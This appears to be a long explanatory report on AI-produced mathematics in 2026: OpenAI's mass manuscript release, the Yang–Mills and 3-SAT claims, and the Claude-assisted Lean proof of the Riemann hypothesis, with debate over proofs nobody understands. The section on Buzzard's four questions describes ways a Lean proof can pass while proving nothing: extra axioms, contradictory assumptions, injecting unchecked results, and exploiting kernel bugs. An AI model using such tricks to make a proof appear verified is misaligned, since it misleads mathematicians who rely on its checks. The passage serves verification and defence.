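On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same internal model. It put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and grouped them into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, alternative proofs of it and further consequences.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation because it had saturated the company's existing mathematics benchmarks. Most results followed one fixed procedure, which OpenAI described as a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, had used thousands of agents. OpenAI's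 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate because a family isn't the same as a problem, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI released statistics on the model's attempts and ten summaries of its reasoning, but not the prompts.

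It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of some of them, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's enquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of these "open problems" have no history of failed attempts, and solving them is weaker evidence of ability.

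Other problems in the release are famous. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the following results.

- The Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. It implies that for many optimisation problems, the known fast methods of finding approximate answers are already the best possible, unless P = NP.
- An answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, which asks whether certain infinite algebras built from different groups are really the same.
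- A limit on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, none of which would have a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.
- A special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, for a class of highly symmetric geometric objects called CM abelian varieties.

The last two were exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable.

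### How many manuscripts, and how many with Lean code

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, which is why Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* counts 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

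None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Estimates of the share of papers with Lean code range from 40% to 45%. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, gives both "around 45%" and a count of 290, which is 40% of 722, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Techno-Science says 42% of the main results have Lean code. The figures probably differ because they measure different things at different times, as OpenAI has promised to keep adding code.

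All of these figures overstate how much Lean has confirmed. Buzzard finds that for about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were complete.

### Four questions about a proof checked in Lean

Buzzard thinks Lean code is an important signal, but he says readers should ask four questions before relying on AI-generated code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His version lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but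 would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

Paper 194 in OpenAI's release contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question about the multiplicities of rings that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls that result "already an impressive achievement".

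An expert can spot such a gap quickly if the statement is short, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong list would make the theorem false.

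Next, someone has to compile the code by running it through Lean. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code then compiled. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release and found them internally consistent, though he understood none of them.

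The third question is needed because code can compile without proving the statement it seems to prove. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute warns about extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and about contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem. If a file first assumes that some number is both even and odd, any theorem follows. Another discussion in the archive describes a program that adds a false result to Lean's list of established facts without sending it to the kernel. Lean treats everything on that list as already checked by the kernel, so a later proof can use the false result without causing an error.

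A tool called Comparator guards against these tricks. Someone writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the AI's proof goes in a separate file. The user also lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones, according to the Lean documentation. Comparator then checks that the AI's file proves the same statement. It can't check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. OpenAI supplied a challenge file for paper 194, but that file contains the corollary.

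Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it because of an error in how it handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

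Patrick Hulin found another kernel error with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026). The error didn't affect checks with Comparator. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared as checked in Lean 4.33.1 (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The next version of Lean corrected the fault.

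These were errors in the software. The logic behind Lean has stronger support, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took about 20 years of human work. He cites a 1997 result by Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. Hales finds "some reassurance" in this, because a contradiction in the logic would be a problem for set theory too.

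Comparator can also run a second, independently written kernel called nanoda to protect against programming errors, so a false proof would have to pass both. This is worth doing for OpenAI's release because a false proof of something experts already believed might not raise suspicion, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture did so at once. Buzzard has no reason to think that any of the released proofs would fail these tests, but many of them had not undergone all the tests by mid-November.

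### What specialists have made of the papers

Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the papers without Lean code.

Many of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the papers he read. Citations had been a weakness of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and unit distance papers.

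*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that the release contains "astonishing and important mathematics" but shows "a remarkable disregard for readers". It also reports that many papers differ from their Lean code, as Hansen's team had found with Navier–Stokes. It argues that even a perfect Lean proof has little value if people can't learn from it or reuse it.

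### Three more claims on 26 October

Twenty days after the bulk release, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and tried a different way of publishing each one.

The mathematical result is a claimed proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. According to OpenAI, it also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane, such a set can have zero area, but the conjecture says that it must still be two-dimensional in a technical sense, and likewise n-dimensional in n dimensions. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes. OpenAI released this manuscript without appointing reviewers, and experts were only beginning to study it at the end of October.

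The computer science result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The task is to set each of n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped to propose in 1999, any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0. Better methods could lower the exponent, but not below δn.

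OpenAI's model produced an algorithm that supposedly does better than this for every δ and also counts all the solutions. The algorithm would still be too slow to settle the P versus NP problem. OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic announced a disproof on the same day, also with a Lean version. Two proofs would be stronger evidence than one if the companies worked independently.

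Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising a review of the claims with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. They stressed that they aren't certifying the claims by taking part. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that nobody had independently verified either proof when the news broke. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the result could make around 50 of his papers irrelevant or mean they need another look.

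### The Yang–Mills proof

The most contentious result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis for physicists' description of several fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the quantum version exists as a rigorous theory and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI said it had proved existence but withheld the 1,147-page argument while David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov examined it.

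On 10 November these five physicists said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the code corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who co-wrote the official problem description with Jaffe, called the result a "very important milestone". He noted that it built on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and guessed that a proof of the mass gap is still far off.

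Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that OpenAI has solved even the existence half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that Jaffe and Witten's description excludes existence proofs that rely only on compactness. Such an argument shows that some sequence of approximate theories approaches a limit, but establishes little about the limit. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 has a sublist that closes in on some number, but this doesn't tell you which one. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and doesn't establish the further properties that the description requires.

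This dispute is about Buzzard's first question, which compiling the code can't settle. Witten's praise shows the work may be important even if Woit is right about the prize. OpenAI's broader claims have less support. About a month after the announcement, the committee released the full manuscript, which also covers two theories that include matter particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the assessments of those parts "highly incomplete". OpenAI had called one of the two theories a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, but Woit objects that it lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

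### More proofs than experts can read

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to read the October release's list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages. A referee who spent one week on each of the 722 papers would need 14 years. Specialists can divide the work, but only a few people can judge any one paper, and they have their own research to do.

The Association for Human Mathematics called the mass release a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The company describes the manuscripts as raw research data and says it wants to push the frontier of knowledge and help others make progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that, for the October physics and computer science results, the company recruited experts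 as "shepherds" to turn such data into scientific understanding.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI set up in September, had advised against choosing individual reviewers in this way. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel worried that the practice gives some researchers early access, lets a company benefit from their reputations and biases who does the reviewing. It recommended that companies publish results in scientific repositories, explain how they selected the problems and pay for expert analysis. It also called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills proof. The five physicists replied that they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But the claim was already in the news, and outsiders had no proof to check for the first two weeks.

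OpenAI gets the first headlines for these results, but it says it won't seek academic credit for them. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the experts who explain the results will get credit for their own papers and are responsible for citing the earlier work that the model used. These experts do much of the slower work that makes a result useful. They are unpaid, according to the Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, although OpenAI is funding a conference and giving $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which supports research.

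Tao argues that mathematicians should give less prestige to whoever proves a theorem first, and more to those who explain, referee and improve the proof, work that is now in short supply. Impagliazzo also expects AI to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain. But he told AFP, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that this arrangement might last only "until next year, when AI progresses further".

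## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster posted their second Navier–Stokes claim. Many mathematicians consider the hypothesis the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He put a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website, but no written proof. Within a day volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

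### What the hypothesis says about prime numbers

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many there are. The first million numbers contain 78,498 primes, and his method gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the error, here 129, can become.

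In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and it also equals the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p, which is why it holds information about them. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. There it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. His hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2, so that they lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

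To see how zeros affect primes, let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(n) for n up to X is roughly X, and the error is essentially a sum of waves, one for each zero. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like X^β. The zeros lie symmetrically about the line, so any zero to the left of it has a partner to the right that produces a bigger wave. The error is therefore smallest when all the zeros lie on the line, in which case it grows like √X, apart from a logarithmic factor.

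The limit of 7/8 that OpenAI claimed in October allows an error of about X^(7/8). For X = 10¹², that is about 32 billion, compared with one million for √X. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

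Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes ending in 7. Mathematicians call this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but they often use the same name for a claim about much larger families of functions, which the code doesn't cover.

### Six weeks with Claude

According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline in Alpöge's note starts on 6 October with a determinant that OpenAI had announced that day, so the work began from a rival company's AI result. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge tried various approaches in October, including one on the 20th that focused on the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods, and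 the generalised result followed a day later.

Alpöge says he chose the approach. He had Claude work on combining two ideas from a simpler toy problem. One of the ideas had already given a surprisingly easy proof, in that setting, of a relative of the Riemann hypothesis. He then found a situation in number theory that resembled the toy problem. From that point, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He says this happened tens of times but gives only one example, in which Claude worked out how long a certain chain of transformations had to be.

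Reports differ on who thought of the chain itself. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude, while *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times) credits Alpöge. In the note, Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us to examine" such chains, and he credits Claude by name only for the length.

Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Their achievement is different in kind from the unit distance proof, which needed one prompt and no mathematical guidance. Alpöge is a professional number theorist, and he used a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released. He also works for Anthropic, so outsiders would want to see his conversations with Claude before relying on his account of who did what.

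Alpöge is frank about how much he doesn't understand. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics."

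The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it.

### From Stepanov's polynomials to whole numbers

Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a version of the Riemann hypothesis that André Weil had already proved by harder methods. This version concerns the number of solutions, modulo a prime p, to equations such as y² = f(x), where f is a polynomial. About half of the p possible values of x make f(x) a nonzero square, and the claim is that the error in this estimate is at most a constant times √p. Stepanov's proof has three steps.

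1. Construct a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a zero of multiplicity m at each x for which f(x) is a nonzero square. A zero of multiplicity m at a means that (x − a)ᵐ divides the polynomial.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If there are N such values of x, then N × m is at most D, so N is at most D/m.
3. Choose m to be about √p. The degree D can then be low enough to show that N is at most p/2 plus a constant times √p.

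A similar argument for the values that aren't squares gives the limit in the other direction.

The difficulty is finding something like multiplicity for whole numbers. For polynomials one can detect it with derivatives, since (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are both zero at 3, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

Alpöge and Claude's substitute is a chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with very many symmetries, and many such functions contain information about whole numbers. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. The simplest theta function is the sum 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the squares. According to Alpöge, each lift mimics multiplicity, and for the sum of Λ(n) up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge adds, "And yet, what else could it be?", perhaps because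 Stepanov's multiplicity was also about the square root of the size of the problem.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing the fullest guide to the rest, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explains the main argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to theta functions and to elliptic curves with complex multiplication. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + x, and some of these curves have an extra kind of symmetry called complex multiplication.

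One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 must be 0. High divisibility seems to play the role that multiplicity plays in Stepanov's method, and the limit on size seems to play the role of degree. In the proof, the conflict between divisibility and size leads to estimates with the exponent 1/2.

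Much of the argument is still obscure. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the second version of Rubinstein's exposition, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and that several intermediate results still lack a proof that is easy to follow. It also isn't clear how many of the techniques are necessary. Alpöge lists ingredients ranging from Iwasawa theory to relative trace formulas, two advanced areas of number theory, and expects others to simplify the argument enormously.

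Mathematicians also don't know yet whether the proof contains a new concept. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize this problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating says that when researchers analyzed OpenAI's proof of the 7/8 limit, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine.

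### Checking 17 million lines

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Maier, it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered Kevin Buzzard's four questions about Lean code.

- **The statement.** Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor the point 1, where the function has no finite value, then the real part of s is 1/2.
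- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all of them obtained the same export file, which lists the proof's logical steps in raw form.
- **The theorem proved.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- **Faults in Lean.** Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

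Volunteers ran the checkers on the export file instead of on Alpöge's source code. This guards against malicious code that might interfere with a checker, because the export can't run anything.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented his own checks on a public page. He compiled every file and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, but accepted them once he raised the limit. Maier adds that the copy of Mathlib in the archive is identical to the official one, and that a second build, run without network access, produced the same export as the first. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

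The announcement of full confidence came slightly before the slowest checks finished. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted the files one by one but hadn't finished its run over the complete export. The corresponding stage of the Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for hadn't finished either. No check had rejected the proof. Rubinstein later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

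Volunteers also used the proof to derive a different theorem. Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ · n · log log n

where γ ≈ 0.577 is a standard constant. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that this inequality is true for all such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The combined proof passed a full Comparator run. This gives some extra protection against a subtly wrong statement, since the inequality involves only whole numbers and a logarithm and is easy to read.

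A false proof could have passed all these programs only through a fault they share. That seems very unlikely, even though a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel four months earlier.

### The 250,000 pages, and the 76,000 lines

In his note Alpöge wrote that he had released only code because a written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the draft an "unreadable travesty of slop". The figure spread quickly. Thomas Bloom said it surprised him more than the proof did. Then on 23 November Alpöge said on X that it was a joke. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports his explanation that he finds absurdly large numbers funny. He apologised for the confusion, but the figure was still in circulation on 4 December, in a caption to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

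It may have seemed believable because 17.4 million lines of code, at 70 lines to a page, would fill about 250,000 pages. The code really is that long, and anyone can count the lines, but Alpöge admitted that it contains a lot of obvious garbage.

On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released two shorter versions made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other is more compact, with about 76,000 lines excluding comments and blank lines, less than half a percent of the original. Both prove the same five theorems, namely the Riemann hypothesis and four statements about Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

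So nearly all of the original code was unnecessary, and its length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had guessed that mathematicians working together could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. Two write-ups appeared within about ten days, one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki and one of 1,687 pages by a project called rh-lean-roadmap. AI wrote much of both, and no one has independently reviewed either in full. Someone also needs to compare them with the code, as Hansen's team did for Navier–Stokes.

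Others are already trying to extend the method. On 29 November the company Axiom announced a Lean proof for the Dedekind zeta functions of two kinds of number field. These functions generalize Riemann's zeta function from whole numbers to number fields. The code compiles, but it takes three published theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that Axiom stated them correctly.

### Masullo's draft

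Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the same problem for almost 12 years without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, said Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared a model might reuse his ideas without credit. The New York Times reports this in an article that the blog Off the Kuff reproduces at length.

Masullo wants to prove a broader result than Alpöge's, the hypothesis for Hecke L-functions, a family that includes the Dirichlet ones. Conrad had been commenting on drafts for months, and he and Masullo expected to spend another year on the text before announcing anything. But *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* in Rzeczpospolita reports that a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's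 940-page draft on his blog. Conrad explained that if they had kept quiet, people would have believed that creative mathematics requires AI.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help them look for problems in the draft and had reported some. He gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy works.

The draft contains a formula that relates the positions of the zeros to arithmetical data, and the introduction sketches how Masullo means to deduce from it where the zeros can lie. Page 522, however, has only a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Conrad, who knows the proof better than anyone except its author, calls it credible and free of major gaps. Other mathematicians can't judge the decisive step until Masullo writes it out. Masullo says the paper is "in no way" fit for submission, and experts were still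 working through it in late November. For now it is an unfinished attempt, though its author can answer questions about it.

### Is certainty enough?

James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was 98 or 99% sure that Alpöge's proof was correct on the day it appeared. He was "super excited", but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that nobody fully understood it. He said that practically everyone had already believed the hypothesis and wanted to know why it is true.

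*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) turns this disappointment into a philosophical argument. A traditional proof lets mathematicians see for themselves that a theorem is true, but only if people can understand the proof and pass it on. The ideas they learn from it also lead to further mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done.

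They also acknowledge that published proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The usual reason for trusting such proofs is that someone could, in principle, fill in every step formally. But if this is why mathematicians trust an ordinary proof, it is odd to give less credit to a proof in which every step has been filled in. The Lean proof also doesn't depend on anyone's word in the usual sense, since anybody with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

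The abc conjecture, about how adding whole numbers affects their prime factors, shows what can happen without such a check. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof in more than 500 pages that almost nobody could follow. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts how two mathematicians later reported a "serious, unfixable gap", and Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand him. Years of argument didn't settle whether the proof was right, even though it had a human author who said he understood it. The people who ran the checks on Alpöge's proof reached agreement in a day, without a readable explanation of it.

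Ken Ono, a founding member of Axiom, estimates that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Their results no longer depend on that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* that high confidence in a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it up and study it piece by piece. But Jordan Ellenberg says he personally wouldn't regard 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody can read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both men were speaking before Alpöge's announcement, when such a proof was still hypothetical.

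How mathematicians respond to a proof they don't understand depends on why they don't understand it, as Daniel Litt pointed out in the same series of interviews. If it were too complicated to read in a lifetime, Litt thinks, they would become more confident in something they already believed and carry on much as before. If it only lacked a good explanation, many of them would try to work it out. The rapid shortening of Alpöge's code suggests that this proof only lacks a good explanation, so "empty triumph" is probably too harsh. But mathematicians may still not come to understand it. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by computer 50 years ago, and Tao notes that it still has no conceptually clear proof.

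Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal also thinks Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Conrad has a personal interest because he is Masullo's adviser, but the complaint is serious because Alpöge got the credit while much of the work of explaining the proof was left to people like Rubinstein. But writing the proof up properly might have taken months, during which others would have kept working on a solved problem. Early release also let outsiders check the result and begin explaining it at once.

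Tao compared the achievement to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. His proposal to give more prestige to people who digest proofs fits this case well, because it would reward Rubinstein and Naskręcki for work that the current system treats as secondary. The proposal's weakness is that AI is already doing a large share of the digesting. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects it to overtake people at explaining proofs too, and it would then be hard to say whose explanation deserved the prestige.

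Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, is less concerned that the proof was checked before it was understood. Physicists and biologists often find a result first and work out the reasons later, and he expects mathematics to become more like that, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. He thinks machines are still much better at answering questions than at asking important ones.

### The Clay Institute's prize

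International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* lists three conditions for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

Alpöge's code largely meets the third condition but not the first. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete readable account by December 2026. The two-year waiting period therefore hadn't started, and the institute couldn't award the prize before December 2028.

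The author of the proof doesn't have to write that account. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem to earn a prize so far. He posted his papers online and never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians published the full details, and in 2010 the institute awarded him the prize, which he declined.

The conditions don't settle whether someone can win with a proof that an AI system largely produced. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called Alpöge's announcement one of "historic significance" and said that understanding the proof would take time. He said that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute was still discussing the question and hadn't decided.

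## The first unknown software flaws found by language models

Anyone can check a claimed software flaw by running the program to see whether it fails. A flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, for instance to read private data or take control of a computer. Language models began to find unreported vulnerabilities in 2024.

Less than a year earlier, language models had seemed unsuited to finding software flaws. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah et al., 2023) tested eight leading models on 228 pieces of code. The models' answers could change from one run to the next, their reasoning was often wrong, and they did poorly on real-world cases.

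### Code review, fuzzing and sanitizers

In a code review, an expert reads the source code and looks for assumptions that an attacker could break, such as the assumption that no message is longer than 100 characters. A review can uncover almost any type of flaw, but it is slow, and a large program can have millions of lines.

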